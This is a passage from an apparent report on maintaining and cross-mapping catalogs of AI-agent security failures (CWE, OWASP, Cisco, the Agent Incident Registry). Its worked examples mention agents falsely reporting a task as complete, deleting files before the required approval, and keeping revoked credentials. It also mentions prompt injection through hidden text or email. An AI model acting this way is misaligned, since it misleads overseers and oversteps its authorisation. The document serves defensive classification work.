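| 3.3 | June 2019 | 48 | 1,188 | 4.0% |
| 4.0 | February 2020 | 61 | 1,252 | 4.9% |
| 4.16 | November 2024 | 64 | 1,429 | 4.5% |
| 4.19.1 | January 2026 | 64 | 1,447 | 4.4% |
| 5.0 | October 2026 | 67 | 1,477 | 4.5% |

More than half of all withdrawals came in versions 3.0 and 4.0, when MITRE simplified its tree, and most of those were groupings rather than weaknesses. The rate for weaknesses alone is even lower, at 2.8 percent in twenty years (28 of the 984 MITRE has ever listed).

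The low rate doesn't show that the other entries are sound. CWE-377 and CWE-391 had been in the catalog since 2006, and MITRE can discourage analysts from using a doubtful entry without withdrawing it. By contrast, CWE-1187 lasted only eight months before MITRE found that it duplicated CWE-908. The editors of an agent catalog that starts from predictions should probably expect to withdraw a larger share of entries in the first few years, and if they withdraw none, they may not be checking whether the entries hold up.

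### How other catalogs mark old entries

CWE also has an "obsolete" status for entries that are still valid but have been superseded by something newer. For example, the view listing the 2009 Top 25 is obsolete because newer lists exist, but it still accurately records that year's list. "Deprecated" means that MITRE has withdrawn the entry, usually because it was a duplicate or a mistake. In 2021, 96 entries were obsolete and 61 were deprecated. But MITRE had not actively maintained the status field for years, so users can't assume that an entry without the obsolete label is current.

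ATT&CK, MITRE's catalog of intruders' techniques, labels retired entries according to whether they have a direct replacement. If one technique replaces another, MITRE marks the old one "revoked" and links it to the new one in the data file. MITRE revoked the original PowerShell technique (T1086) when it made PowerShell a sub-technique (T1059.001). A "deprecated" technique has no single replacement. The page for Redundant Access (T1108), for example, lists three alternatives, and an analyst has to decide which one fits.

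CVE marks a record "rejected" when people should stop using its number, for instance because two organizations numbered the same vulnerability. The record stays on the list so that people can see why. CVE doesn't reject a record when the vendor releases a patch, since some customers will still be running the old version. Similarly, editors shouldn't withdraw a failure mode just because good defenses exist.

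The Gene Ontology, a vocabulary biologists use to describe what genes do, has the clearest pointers from old entries to new ones. If a withdrawn term has a "replaced by" pointer, software can safely change the old label. A "consider" pointer leads to a term that might fit, so an expert should check each case. When editors merge two terms, the surviving term keeps the other's number as an alternative identifier, so people can still find it by searching for the old number.

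| Status | What it means | What to do with old labels |
|---|---|---|
| CWE, deprecated | MITRE has withdrawn the entry | Check its page, which may suggest one entry, several or none |
| CWE, obsolete | Still valid, but something newer exists | Keep them |
| ATT&CK, revoked | One technique replaces it | Update them automatically |
| ATT&CK, deprecated | No single technique replaces it | Reread the cases |
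| CVE, rejected | Nobody should use the number | Follow the explanation in the record |
| Gene Ontology, "replaced by" | One term replaces it | Update them automatically |
| Gene Ontology, "consider" | Another term may fit | Have an expert check each case |

An agent catalog should copy the Gene Ontology's two kinds of pointer, which take little work to add and let users see which old labels they can convert automatically. CWE's pointers are less consistent. MITRE withdrew three narrow entries about log files in favor of CWE-532, but only one of the three pages lists CWE-532 in its field for suggestions. The other two mention it only in the description, where software may miss it. CWE-70 refers readers to CWE-632, which MITRE withdrew in the same release. A simple script that follows every pointer before each release could catch references to withdrawn entries.

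### What happened to OWASP's old entries

In its 2026 list for language-model applications, OWASP replaced system prompt leakage with a broader entry, hidden context exposure. A system prompt is the developer's standing instructions to the model. If a bank's assistant reveals those instructions to a customer, the case fits both the old entry and the new one, so software can safely replace the old label with the new one.

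The reverse isn't true. If the assistant instead reveals the description of its payment tool, the case fits the new entry, but an analyst using the 2025 list might have classified it as sensitive information disclosure. Counts for the two entries therefore aren't comparable. In a fuller catalog, OWASP could keep system prompt leakage as a narrower entry under the new one so that companies could continue their old counts.

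The changes between the 2023 and 2025 lists are harder to undo because four old entries lost their names and only one of the four has a simple successor.

| 2023 entry | Where its cases belong in the 2025 list | Can software update the label? |
|---|---|---|
| Model denial of service | Unbounded consumption, which also covers runaway costs | Yes |
| Model theft | Unbounded consumption, if someone copied the model by querying it | No |
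| Insecure plugin design | Mostly excessive agency or improper output handling | No |
| Overreliance | Misinformation, if the model's output was false | No |

Merging entries can lose some of the cases they covered, as with model theft. The 2023 entry covered both copying a model's behavior through many queries and stealing the model's files from a company's servers. Limits on queries help against the first, so it fits under unbounded consumption. They don't stop an employee from copying the files to a disk, and the 2025 list has no obvious place for that case. A company that changed all its old model theft labels to unbounded consumption would count the employee's theft as excessive use of computing power.

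The label for insecure plugin design is also hard to convert. A plugin might run whatever database command the model writes, which is improper output handling, or it might have permission to delete records when it only needs to read them, which is excessive agency. Analysts who kept only the label can't tell which problem the plugin had.

A short page for each dropped entry, with "replaced by" or "consider" pointers, would have helped users without making the list any longer.

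### How to tell whether a failure mode is extinct

CWE has withdrawn 28 entries, but none because the weakness had died out. CWE-365, for example, was an error from the start. In version 5.0, MITRE was still revising two entries about ActiveX, a technology for adding programs to web pages in Internet Explorer, although Microsoft retired that browser for most users in 2022. Keeping such entries is reasonable because old software stays in use for years, and people reading old incident records need the labels for even longer.

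Agents change faster, so editors will more often have an entry with no recent cases. Suppose a catalog has an entry for agents that obey instructions written in invisible text on a web page. Testers try it 300 times on current products and never succeed. There are several possible explanations:

- A filter removes invisible text before the agent sees it. The agent itself may be as easy to fool as ever.
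- The agents now look at a picture of the page, as a person would, and no longer read its code. Invisible text doesn't appear in the picture, but the failure could return if a developer goes back to reading code because it is cheaper.
- The testers reused last year's messages, and developers have since trained their models to ignore those. A new message might still work.
- The failure is extinct, meaning that the conditions for it no longer exist in any agent that people use.

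The number of tests can't settle this by itself. With no successes in 300 attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1 percent (3 divided by 300). At that rate, attackers who plant such text on 10,000 pages that agents visit could succeed about 100 times. The estimate also applies only to messages like the ones the testers tried, and an attacker would try others.

| Explanation | How to check it | What to do with the entry |
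|---|---|---|
| Defenses stop it | Switch off the filter in a test copy and try again | Keep it active |
| New designs avoid it | Test products that still read the page's code | Keep it active while people use those products, and name them in the entry |
| Current tests miss it | Count recent attempts, and have new testers write their own messages | Leave its status alone until the tests are done |
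| It is extinct | Rule out the other three | Mark it dormant |

The test with the filter off is the most informative, but few people outside the developer can run it. It also distinguishes a failure that defenses suppress from one that practitioners overrate, a distinction that could not be drawn from OWASP's incident counts for prompt injection.

Agent catalogs should add a "dormant" status for entries that are well defined but describe failures nobody has been able to cause recently. Analysts should still be allowed to file cases under dormant entries. If editors copied CWE's ban on using withdrawn entries, the first person to see a failure return would have to file it somewhere else, and the editors might not notice.

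The main objection to keeping dormant entries is that they clutter the catalog and take up testers' time. A view that leaves them out solves most of this. Testers can use that view in most months and the full list when there is a reason to retest.

### A procedure for retiring an entry

1. **Reread the cases.** Two people should independently classify a sample of the entry's cases, using the definitions of that entry and its neighbors. If there are no cases, the editors should find out how often anyone has tried to cause the failure.
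2. **Merge two entries if coders can't tell them apart and the same defenses stop both.** If the defenses differ, the entries need clearer definitions instead.
3. **Split an entry if its cases call for different defenses and coders can tell them apart.** If coders can't, the new entries will just produce new disagreements.
4. **Fold an entry into its parent if it is only an example.** MITRE did this with CWE-71. The example can stay on the parent's page.
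5. **Withdraw an entry without a successor only if the failure can't happen or isn't a failure.** A lack of recent cases isn't enough.
6. **Mark an entry dormant if it is well defined but every recent attempt has failed.** The page should record who tried, on which products, with which defenses switched on, and how many times.
7. **Set conditions for retesting.** Testers should try a dormant failure again when agents gain a new way to read or act, when developers change the underlying model or remove a defense, or when someone reports a plausible case. They should also retest after two years if none of these has happened.
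8. **Ask users before making the change.** They may know of cases that the editors have never seen. Four weeks was enough for CWE-365, but companies with thousands of records may need longer.

Expert judgment still matters at several points, especially in deciding whether two defenses are really the same. Recording the reason for each decision lets later editors reverse it if it proves wrong. If they do, they should reactivate the entry's old number so that its history stays in one place.

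### A worked merge

In 2013, MITRE merged CWE-247 and CWE-292 into CWE-350 and left both old pages pointing there. All three entries described programs that trust a computer because of its network name, which an attacker may be able to fake. The duplication was easy to miss because CWE-247 and CWE-292 came from different older classifications.

The same thing can happen when two teams at one company contribute to an agent catalog. Suppose entry 14 is "Agent reports success without finishing the task" and entry 31 is "False claim of completion". The company has 40 records under entry 14 and 25 under entry 31. Five records have both labels, so the two entries cover 60 different records.

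Two coders reread all 60 cases and assign each to one of the two entries. They agree on only 31. If each coder uses each entry half the time, they would agree on 30 by chance, so kappa is (0.517 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or about 0.03. The definitions don't separate the cases. Both entries also have the same defense, which is to check the result of the task instead of relying on the agent's report.

The editors therefore keep entry 14, because more records use it, and add any useful examples from entry 31. They withdraw entry 31 with a "replaced by" pointer, and software changes the old labels. The combined total is 60. A dashboard that added the two old counts would show 65, and the manager might think there had been five more failures than there were.

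### A worked split

MITRE has split entries since at least 2009, when it replaced CWE-217 (failure to protect stored data from modification) with two new weaknesses. CWE-766 covers important data that any part of a program can change directly, and CWE-767 covers private data that a public function exposes.

For an agent catalog, suppose an entry called "Agent keeps access it should have lost" has 50 cases. Two coders reread them and settle their disagreements:

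| What the coders found | Cases | New label |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's credentials lasted much longer than its task | 27 | New entry: credentials expire too late |
| Someone revoked the agent's access, but a copy of the credentials still worked | 16 | New entry: revocation doesn't take effect |
| The record doesn't show which of these happened | 3 | The old entry, now the parent of both new ones |
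| The agent never needed the access in the first place | 4 | An existing entry on unnecessary privileges |

A split makes sense because the defenses differ. Shorter expiry times would have prevented most of the 27 cases, but they would only have limited the damage in the 16 where somebody had already tried to cut off the agent's access. Those 16 cases need a system that finds and disables every copy of the credentials.

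The parent's total falls from 50 to 46 because four cases belonged elsewhere. The editors should publish both figures so that four failures don't seem to have disappeared. Other companies that use the catalog should get "consider" pointers to the two new entries, with a note that the entries differ in whether anyone had revoked the agent's access before it acted.

A company with 5,000 cases could reread a random sample and estimate what share belongs under each new entry. It shouldn't use those shares to label cases nobody has reread. Cases without a new label can stay under the parent entry.

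Keeping the old number for the parent works because 46 of the 50 labels are still right. If 20 of the cases had belonged elsewhere, an analyst could learn very little from an old label, and withdrawing the entry and giving the parent a new number would be better. MITRE did this with CWE-613, whose old cases included at least some cases of session fixation. Its new parent, CWE-1462, has no old cases, so anyone who finds that number on a record knows the analyst used the new definition.

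## Mapping between rival catalogs

Editors can decide which entry replaces one they retire from their own catalog, but nobody has that authority across catalogs. If a case has one label in Cisco's framework and another in OWASP's list, someone has to compare the definitions and publish the result in a crosswalk, a table that relates the entries of one catalog to those of another.

### Why there are so many catalogs

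Catalogs multiplied partly because their users need different things. A list of weaknesses suits a developer and a list of events suits a bank's risk officer, so even careful editors would end up with different entries.

Publishers also start new lists for their own reasons. Cisco called the existing frameworks essential but built another because they "didn't fully capture how AI could be manipulated". It also needs labels that its detection software can apply. Version 1 of its framework separated prompt injection from jailbreaks, although Cisco expected five researchers to disagree on how to sort the hardest attacks. The overlap made the labels for its detectors worse, so version 2 puts both under goal hijacking and separates them only at a lower level. A catalog for developers might reasonably separate them at the top level, because the defenses can differ.

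The technology has also changed quickly. OWASP already covered excessive agency in its list for language-model applications when it made a separate list for agents. Sotiropoulos and colleagues introduced the new list by noting that chatbots had developed within a single year into agents that plan and act. Cisco revised its framework after nine months.

The number of possible links grows quickly. OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) connects 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to controls in 25 frameworks. That makes 1,275 vulnerability-framework pairs, even before choosing specific controls.

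### Three meanings of "excessive agency"

OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines the term as a vulnerability that lets a model's bad output lead to a damaging action. It doesn't matter whether the output was bad because of a hallucination or because of an attacker. OWASP gives three root causes:

- Excessive functionality: the agent only has to read documents, but its tool can also delete them.
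- Excessive permissions: the tool only has to read a database, but it logs in with an account that can change the data.
- Excessive autonomy: the tool deletes a user's documents without asking for confirmation.

MITRE's *CWE-250*, the entry for unnecessary privileges, lists "excessive agency" as an alternate term. MITRE mentions functionality and permissions but not autonomy, and warns that the term "might apply to multiple weaknesses". The omission matters for an agent whose job is to delete old files. The agent needs permission to delete, so it has no unnecessary privilege, but it has excessive autonomy if it never asks before deleting.

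CWE-250 also covers software with no AI in it. For example, a March 2026 record in GCVE, a European alternative to the CVE list, lists a flaw in Dell's PowerScale OneFS storage software under CWE-250. Anyone searching CWE-250 for cases of excessive agency would also find flaws like this one.

Cisco applies the term to an agent that exceeds its authority without an outside instruction to do so. If the instruction came from outside the agent, Cisco classifies the case as goal hijacking.

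Three invented cases show how much the count depends on the definition.

| Case | OWASP (2025) | CWE-250 | Cisco |
|---|---|---|---|
| A malicious email makes an assistant forward private messages. The assistant only had to read mail, but its tool could also send it. | Yes | Yes | No, goal hijacking |
| An agent that needs permission to delete files is told to wait for approval. It deletes them at once, and no software enforces the wait. | Yes | No | Yes |
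| An auditor finds that an agent has administrator rights it has never used. | Yes | Yes | No, the agent did nothing |

Of these cases, three count as excessive agency under OWASP's definition, two under CWE-250 and one under Cisco's label. No case here fits both CWE-250 and Cisco's label, though both probably apply to the database deletion during a code freeze.

A supplier using Cisco's definition could therefore report no excessive agency while all its agents run with administrator rights they don't need. The report would be accurate, but it would mislead a buyer who assumed OWASP's definition.

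### What a crosswalk should record

In *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines*, Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan (2024) describe how the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) compares documents on security and privacy. They complain that many crosswalks show only that two items are related. For example, a crosswalk might link a standard's "identity governance" control to NIST's control for managing accounts without showing whether the two are the same, whether one is part of the other, or whether one has to come first. The reader still has to read both documents to find out.

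NIST's glossary entry *Relationship* lists five options that are more informative. *SKOS Reference*, a standard for publishing vocabularies from the web standards body W3C, has a similar set. It was written for library subject headings and similar lists, but its relations also work for failure modes.

| How entry A relates to entry B | NIST's term | Nearest SKOS term | Example | What happens to A's cases |
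|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Equal | exactMatch | CWE-443 duplicated CWE-113 | All of them can move to B |
| Narrower | Subset of | broadMatch | OWASP's system prompt leakage is narrower than its hidden context exposure | All of them count toward B, but B also has others |
| Broader | Superset of | narrowMatch | Cisco's goal hijacking in version 2 is broader than in version 1 | Someone has to reread them |
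| Overlapping | Intersects with | None | OWASP's excessive agency and CWE-250 | Someone has to reread them |
| None | No relationship | None | Cisco's goal drift and OWASP's agent goal hijack | None of them belongs under B |

In the last example, Cisco's goal drift and OWASP's goal hijack don't match, despite their similar names. Goal drift requires that no outside instruction changed the agent's goal, while goal hijack requires that an attacker changed it. Recording "none" for such pairs is useful because a blank could also mean that nobody has compared them.

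The two standards also express direction in opposite ways. In NIST's scheme, "A is a superset of B" means A is the broader entry, while in SKOS, "A broadMatch B" means B is the broader one. An editor converting a crosswalk from one format to the other can easily reverse every hierarchical link.

These five relations suit mapping one list of failures to another, but not mapping failures to controls, because a safeguard isn't a kind of failure. For mapping failures to controls, Scarfone and colleagues have a different set of relations based on whether one item supports another. The supporting item can be one way of achieving the other, a necessary part of it, or something that has to come first. In one of their examples, identity governance is a necessary part of managing accounts but only a prerequisite for controlling how information flows, a difference that would be lost if both links were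 just labeled "related".

NIST also asks mappers to state whether they are comparing items by their wording, their meaning or the results of carrying them out. For example, OWASP and Cisco both have an entry named "Excessive agency", so a mapper who compared only the names would call the entries equal, even though their meanings only partly overlap.

MITRE has a "Fit" column for recording how well two items correspond but doesn't always fill it in. As of version 4.20, the column was blank for all 16 links from the CWE-250 page to other classifications and standards. One link leads to a Java rule about reducing privileges before a program unpacks stored data. The rule is plainly a narrow special case, which MITRE could have noted with one word in the column.

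Mappers should first write down who will use the crosswalk and why, what kinds of items it relates and in which direction, and how complete it will be. For agent catalogs, they should also record the edition of each list, as MITRE does on its CWE-250 page by naming OWASP's 2025 list.

Trying to map two catalogs completely rarely makes sense. Comparing the roughly 170 techniques and sub-techniques in ATLAS with the 956 weaknesses in CWE would mean checking more than 160,000 pairs. Scarfone and colleagues recommend recording only the strongest direct relationships, because a crosswalk full of weak links isn't useful.

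Mappers can test a proposed relation on real cases. Suppose they take 30 cases filed under A and 30 filed under B, and apply both definitions to all 60. If all 30 of A's cases fit B but only 12 of B's fit A, A is probably narrower. Even so, up to about 10 percent of A's cases could fall outside B (3/30, by the rule of three). Cisco's internal guidelines would help with this test because they include examples on both sides of each boundary.

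### How errors grow along a chain

People often combine a crosswalk from catalog A to catalog B with one from B to C to get from A to C. If each step is right for 90 percent of cases and the errors are unrelated, two steps are right for 81 percent and five for 59 percent. Errors in crosswalks are usually related, though, and the result can be far worse.

Suppose several companies share 205 incident records. Cisco's label for excessive agency applies to 50 of them, and 45 of those also meet OWASP's definition. OWASP's definition applies to 200 records in all, and 160 of those involve unnecessary privileges (CWE-250). Mapping Cisco's label to OWASP's is therefore right for 90 percent of cases, and mapping OWASP's to CWE-250 is right for 80 percent. Multiplying these rates suggests that 36 of Cisco's 50 cases (72 percent) belong under CWE-250.

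The full table gives a different answer.

| Labels that apply | Unnecessary privileges | No unnecessary privileges | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco and OWASP | 7 | 38 | 45 |
| OWASP only | 153 | 2 | 155 |
| Cisco only | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 160 | 45 | 205 |

Only seven of Cisco's 50 cases involve unnecessary privileges. Software that followed the links automatically would file all 50 under CWE-250 and mislabel 43 of them. A company that cut its agents' permissions in response would see less improvement than it expected.

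The estimate fails because OWASP's entry contains two different groups. Most of its cases involve agents with too many permissions, while a minority involve agents that had the right permissions but acted without asking. Cisco's label covers only the minority. Nobody could have seen this from the two percentages alone, which are consistent with anywhere from 5 to 45 of Cisco's cases falling under CWE-250.

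In SKOS, W3C lets software follow a chain of exact matches but not a chain of close ones, to avoid "compound errors". Even an exact match followed by a broader one doesn't automatically produce a new link. Scarfone and colleagues similarly warn against assuming that A supports B in the same way that B supports C, because each crosswalk has its own purpose and assumptions.

Some mappings can be chained safely. If every case of A is a case of B, and every case of B is a case of C, then every case of A is a case of C, at least if both crosswalks use the same edition of B. But if A only overlaps B, and B only overlaps C, A and C may have no cases in common. The same is true if A and C merely share a broader entry. Coding agents' failures and email assistants' failures are all agent failures, but that doesn't make any coding agent's failure an email assistant's failure.

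When the count matters, rereading the cases is better. Two people could reread fifty records in perhaps a few days, and this would compare A with C directly.

### The Agent Incident Registry

Rereading cases requires a collection of incidents that different publishers can all use. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of 487 records of agent-related events that became public between 2022 and September 5, 2026.

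The team searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, court records and the press. They found 602 candidates and removed 115 by merging duplicates. Each record needs a working link and a supporting quotation from the source. Another 52 leads had no retrievable source, so the team kept them out of the registry and its statistics. Record numbers are permanent, and if two records turn out to describe the same event, the old number becomes an alias.

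Unlike many databases, the registry separately records who or what acted, how the event became public, and whether anyone was harmed. For example, researchers showed in June 2025 that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data. Their paper's title calls this a real-world exploit, but the registry classifies it as a demonstration because nobody documented harm to a customer.

| How the event became public | Records | Records with real harm |
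|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in ordinary use | 110 | 92 |
| Safety failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Researchers or vendors disclosed a vulnerability | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Kumar and colleagues also coded the records using OWASP's agentic Top 10. They judged 451 to be within the list's scope. They labeled the other 36, mostly perception and planning failures in systems without generative AI, "out of scope" instead of leaving the code blank.

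The 451 records have 964 codes in total, an average of 2.14 each. Of these records, 350 have more than one code and 101 have just one. An analyst who had to choose one OWASP label per case would therefore discard information in more than three-quarters of them.

The rules for assigning codes are short enough to compare with other catalogs' definitions:

| OWASP code | Evidence the registry requires |
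|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | An attacker's instructions or content redirected the agent |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse | The agent used a legitimate tool unsafely but stayed within its privileges |
| ASI03 Identity & Privilege Abuse | Someone or something abused credentials, delegated authority or inherited privileges |
| ASI04 Supply Chain | A plugin, model, dataset or other component was hostile or compromised |
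| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | Code ran, or escaped a sandbox, where it should not have been able to |
| ASI06 Memory & Context Poisoning | Corrupted stored context affected what the agent did later |
| ASI07 Inter-Agent Communication | Someone forged, replayed, intercepted or altered a message between agents |
| ASI08 Cascading Failures | A fault spread beyond the place where it started |
| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust | A person relied too much on wrong or deceptive output and took the harmful action |
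| ASI10 Rogue Agents | The agent acted harmfully or deceptively outside its function or authority, including when an attacker operated it |

These rules settle some boundaries that OWASP's titles leave open. Tool misuse applies only if the agent stayed within its privileges, which separates it from privilege abuse. ASI09 applies only if a person took the harmful action, so an agent's false report doesn't qualify by itself. But ASI10 is very broad, and it includes agents that attackers operate, which are very different from the usual idea of a "rogue" agent.

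Under these rules, "excessive agency" has no single counterpart in OWASP's own agentic list. If an agent deleted files without asking, the case would be tool misuse if the agent had the right to delete them, a rogue agent if deleting them was outside its task, and privilege abuse if it used inherited privileges that it should not have had. A company that has counted cases of excessive agency can't carry its total over to the agentic list without rereading them.

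The codes are less reliable than they might look. A curator had earlier assigned at least one of the codes for 271 records, while automatic rules assigned all the codes for 175 and 5 needed an override. A second person checked the registry's original labels for all 487 records with those labels in view, so there is no measure of independent agreement. The registry does store the reason for every code, which makes mistakes easier to find. Kumar and colleagues caution that giving every record in scope at least one code doesn't validate OWASP's categories. That seems right, because a list with a single catch-all category would also cover every record.

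They mainly warn that the counts describe what people published, not how often agents fail. Of the 336 records in which a generative AI agent acted, 81 (24 percent) involved real harm. But 75 of the 336 came from one security researcher's website, and none of those involved real harm. Excluding that site raises the share to 31 percent, and excluding the ten largest sources raises it to 40 percent.

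For the same reason, the figures on autonomy are weaker evidence that autonomy is dangerous than they seem. Real harm appears in 8 percent of the records for simple assistants and 54 percent of those for fully autonomous systems. But most records about assistants are vulnerabilities that researchers disclosed before anyone was hurt, while more than half of those about fully autonomous systems are real attacks or accidents. When the team gave each autonomy level in the full registry the same mix of sources, the share of records showing real harm ranged only from 34 to 45 percent.

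One record can represent a single mistaken deletion or a campaign with thousands of victims. For 390 of the 487 records, the sources don't show how well any safeguards worked, so readers can't use the registry to compare defenses. The team works for a company that sells security products for agents and discloses this as a conflict of interest. It plans a correction process independent of the company, but that process wasn't running when the team froze the data.

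The registry is still just as useful for comparing catalogs. If people applied Cisco's and Microsoft's entries to the same 451 records, they could count how many cases each pair of entries has in common and replace a guess such as "related" with a relation based on evidence. They should also code OWASP's entries by hand, at least for the 175 records that have only automatic codes. The measured overlap would apply only to this collection, but one well-documented case that fits only one of two entries is enough to disprove a claim that they are equal.

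The registry can also show what a set of tests leaves out. Kumar and colleagues compared it with InjecAgent, a benchmark of 1,054 cases in which a tool's response contains hidden instructions. The benchmark covers three of the registry's twelve kinds of system. Every case involves an attacker, so the benchmark doesn't test for the 92 recorded safety failures that had no attacker.

### A crosswalk to a certification standard

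AIUC-1 is a standard against which companies can have their AI agents certified. In May 2026, OWASP published a crosswalk between the standard's requirements and the OWASP agentic Top 10. According to OWASP's *AIUC-1* (2026), a company that follows the standard can use the crosswalk to look up which of OWASP's risks its controls address, and a team that starts from a risk such as memory poisoning can use it to find the relevant controls.

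The crosswalk also lists eight areas in which AIUC-1 may need new or broader requirements, including agсents' identities, containment of agents while they run, and proof of where components came from. This list is probably the most useful part, because a table of links can make a standard look more complete than it is. If each of ten risks has at least one control beside it, a reader may assume that the standard covers all ten.

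The relations for controls fit this crosswalk better than "broader" or "narrower". Suppose a standard requires each agent to have its own identity. That is a necessary part of preventing privilege abuse, since nobody can limit an agent's privileges if it shares an account with its user. It also helps against rogue agents, because staff can cut off one agent without stopping the others, but it doesn't prevent an agent from going rogue. If the crosswalk recorded both links as "related", a company certified to the standard might think it had dealt with both risks equally well.

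A crosswalk like this can also go out of date when either publisher revises its catalog. If OWASP reorders its list or a new edition of AIUC-1 fills some of the gaps, someone has to update the links. The crosswalk should state which edition of each catalog it maps and name the person or group responsible for the next check.

### Who looks after the numbers

Catalogs can also multiply because people stop trusting that the main one will survive. On April 15, 2025, MITRE warned the CVE program's board that its contract with the US government, which covered both the CVE list of vulnerabilities and the CWE list of weaknesses, would expire the next day. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) extended the contract at the last moment.

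Several alternatives gained attention within weeks. Members of CVE's board announced a foundation to secure the program's future. Luxembourg's computer incident center launched GCVE, which lets organizations issue numbers without depending on a central authority. The European Union opened its own vulnerability database that May, although EU law had called for one before the scare.

These databases can stay compatible because each record describes one flaw. The record for the flaw in Dell's storage software has a number from GitHub and lists the CVE number as an alias. Both numbers refer to the same flaw, so software can merge the records safely. The record also uses CWE's label for the weakness, so even an alternative to CVE depends on MITRE's list of weaknesses.

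Aliases wouldn't work nearly as well for types of failure. If CWE disappeared and two organizations each wrote a replacement for CWE-250, their definitions would probably differ on borderline cases, as the definitions of excessive agency do. Old records would still cite CWE-250, but people would disagree about what it covered. A backup of the full text, with its history, is therefore more important for a catalog of failure modes than for a list of individual vulnerabilities.

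Agent catalogs may be more fragile than CWE was. Microsoft's and Cisco's depend on company priorities, which could change, and university projects often lose their staff when a grant ends. OWASP depends on volunteers and sponsors. A publisher can reduce the risk by using a license that lets others copy and continue the catalog, keeping a copy with an independent archive, and naming a successor in advance. It could also donate the catalog to another organization. The Agent Control Standard, a set of rules for controlling agents as they run, was donated to OWASP by its developers in 2026. A donation doesn't guarantee funding, but it means the standard no longer depends on how its original developers fare.

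### One common catalog or several

A single catalog would remove much of this work. Companies could add up their incidents without converting labels, and new staff would have only one set of definitions to learn. By comparison, mapping seven catalogs directly to one another takes 21 crosswalks. Each change to a catalog affects six of them, so if every catalog changes once a year, someone has to make 42 checks a year. Checking every monthly release of ATLAS would add another 66.

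A single catalog would have to suit both developers and risk officers, and it would depend on one group of editors and perhaps one funder. CWE's editors are experienced and careful, but version 5.0 added no weakness specific to AI, and companies that needed names for new agent failures in 2026 could not wait for CWE to add them.

A compromise is to map every catalog to one central list. NIST does roughly this by asking other organizations to map their documents to its own. Seven catalogs would then need only six crosswalks, and 12 checks a year if each catalog changed annually. But getting from one outer catalog to another always takes two steps, which is what caused the error in the example with Cisco's label.

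OWASP's agentic list is already becoming the central list in practice, because both the Agent Incident Registry and the AIUC-1 crosswalk use it. It works well for searching, since someone who wants incidents involving poisoned memory can look up ASI06, and an extra label or two does no harm. It is less suitable for counting because most records in the registry need more than one of its codes.

To count incidents, publishers would do better to agree on a short list of observable events, such as an agent deleting data or sending it to the wrong person, and to use it in incident records alongside their own labels. They could keep their catalogs and still disagree about why agents fail. Agreeing on even 20 or 30 such events would take some negotiation, but it is a much smaller task than merging CWE, ATLAS and OWASP's lists. Publishers could test the definitions on the registry's records before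 adopting them.

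## How catalogs are gamed and how to guard against it

Once buyers, insurers and certifiers rely on a catalog, people have reasons to influence it. A vendor can push for an entry that its own product addresses. A researcher can inflate the count under an entry by filing weak or duplicate reports. A company can claim to "cover" an entry when its product catches only a few of the cases under it. All of this can happen without dishonesty. For example, a firm that sells defenses against one failure sees it every day and may sincerely think it matters most.

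### The dispute over the 2017 OWASP Top 10

OWASP's original Top 10, which covers web applications, drew a dispute over vendor influence in 2017. The April draft of *OWASP Top 10* (Williams and Wichers, 2017) proposed a new entry, A7, "Insufficient Attack Protection". It covered applications that can't detect, respond to and block attacks, or whose owners can't patch them quickly. The A7 page suggested web application firewalls, which filter traffic before it reaches an application, and runtime application self-protection (RASP), which blocks attacks from inside the running application.

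Jeff Williams, who created the Top 10, was the founder and chief technology officer of Contrast Security, which sold RASP. OWASP (2015) had welcomed Contrast as a corporate member and sponsor two years earlier. Contrast was one of the 11 firms that supplied the draft's main data sets. Another was Aspect Security, which had led the Top 10 since 2003. Williams signed the draft as the project's creator and coauthor, without naming an employer.

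Some critics objected to the conflict of interest. In *OWASP Top 10 2017 draft released*, the security blogger juerkkil (2017) accused Contrast of lobbying for the entry and thought people were right to question OWASP's independence. Johansson's talk *OWASP Top 10 2017* (2018), which used material from the project's next leader, summed up one complaint about the new entries as "failure to buy a tool". TechBeacon expected many companies to struggle to comply with A7 unless they installed third-party products.

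Others objected that A7 was the wrong kind of entry. A static website may have no firewall and still give an attacker nothing to exploit, and juerkkil pointed out that adding a firewall would only give the attacker another program to target. Miessler (2017), who had led several OWASP projects, liked the idea behind A7 but complained that the Top 10 mixed vulnerabilities with categories of vulnerability and other things. Miessler also thought the draft weakened its authority by promoting specific companies and products.

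Waratek also asked OWASP to remove A7, though it sold RASP and could have gained from the entry. It argued that vendors should supply data and insight but should not lead a project if they appear to benefit from the result.

A7 also had supporters. *OWASP Top 10 A7 Thoughts* (raesene, 2017) noted that almost every application already has some attack protection, since it locks an account after too many wrong passwords. On this reading, A7 didn't require anyone to buy a firewall or RASP.

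Williams (2017), in *Adding "A7: Insufficient Attack Protection" to the OWASP Top 10*, replied that anyone could contribute data or comment on the draft, but very few did. The project had always asked experts for some forward-looking entries, and people had made similar accusations in 2013. Williams also argued that Contrast and Aspect gained far more from other entries, such as SQL injection. That may be true, but it doesn't answer the objection, because an entry on SQL injection helps every security company, while A7 would have helped a much smaller group. More relevantly, over 20 vendors were building and selling RASP, so Contrast would not have been the only one to gain.

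The staff member who oversaw OWASP's projects wrote in OWASP (2017) that the release was the most open so far and that they had seen no violation of OWASP's rules. This was a fair defense of the people involved, but it also suggests that the rules were too weak, because they allowed someone to help write the list while running a company that sold a product for one of its new entries.

Williams and Wichers handed the project over to Andrew van der Stock after the draft's reception, according to CyberScoop's *OWASP postpones publication of Top 10 app vulnerabilities draft* (2017). The new team set out its rules in August, in OWASP (2017), and described others when it released the final list:

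- At least two unrelated people lead the project at all times.
- Data determine eight of the ten entries, and a survey of practitioners determines the other two.
- The team edits the list in public, so anyone can see who suggested a change and what happened to it.
- Every entry should be testable in principle, and developers should be able to deal with it without paid tools.

The final list came out in November instead of July or August, and it dropped both new entries, A7 and the one on unprotected APIs. According to OWASP (2017), it drew on 23 data sets covering more than 114,000 applications, compared with about 50,000 for the draft. OWASP also added two entries based on the survey, which more than 500 people answered. One was insufficient logging and monitoring, although OWASP acknowledged that many people considered it a missing control rather than a weakness.

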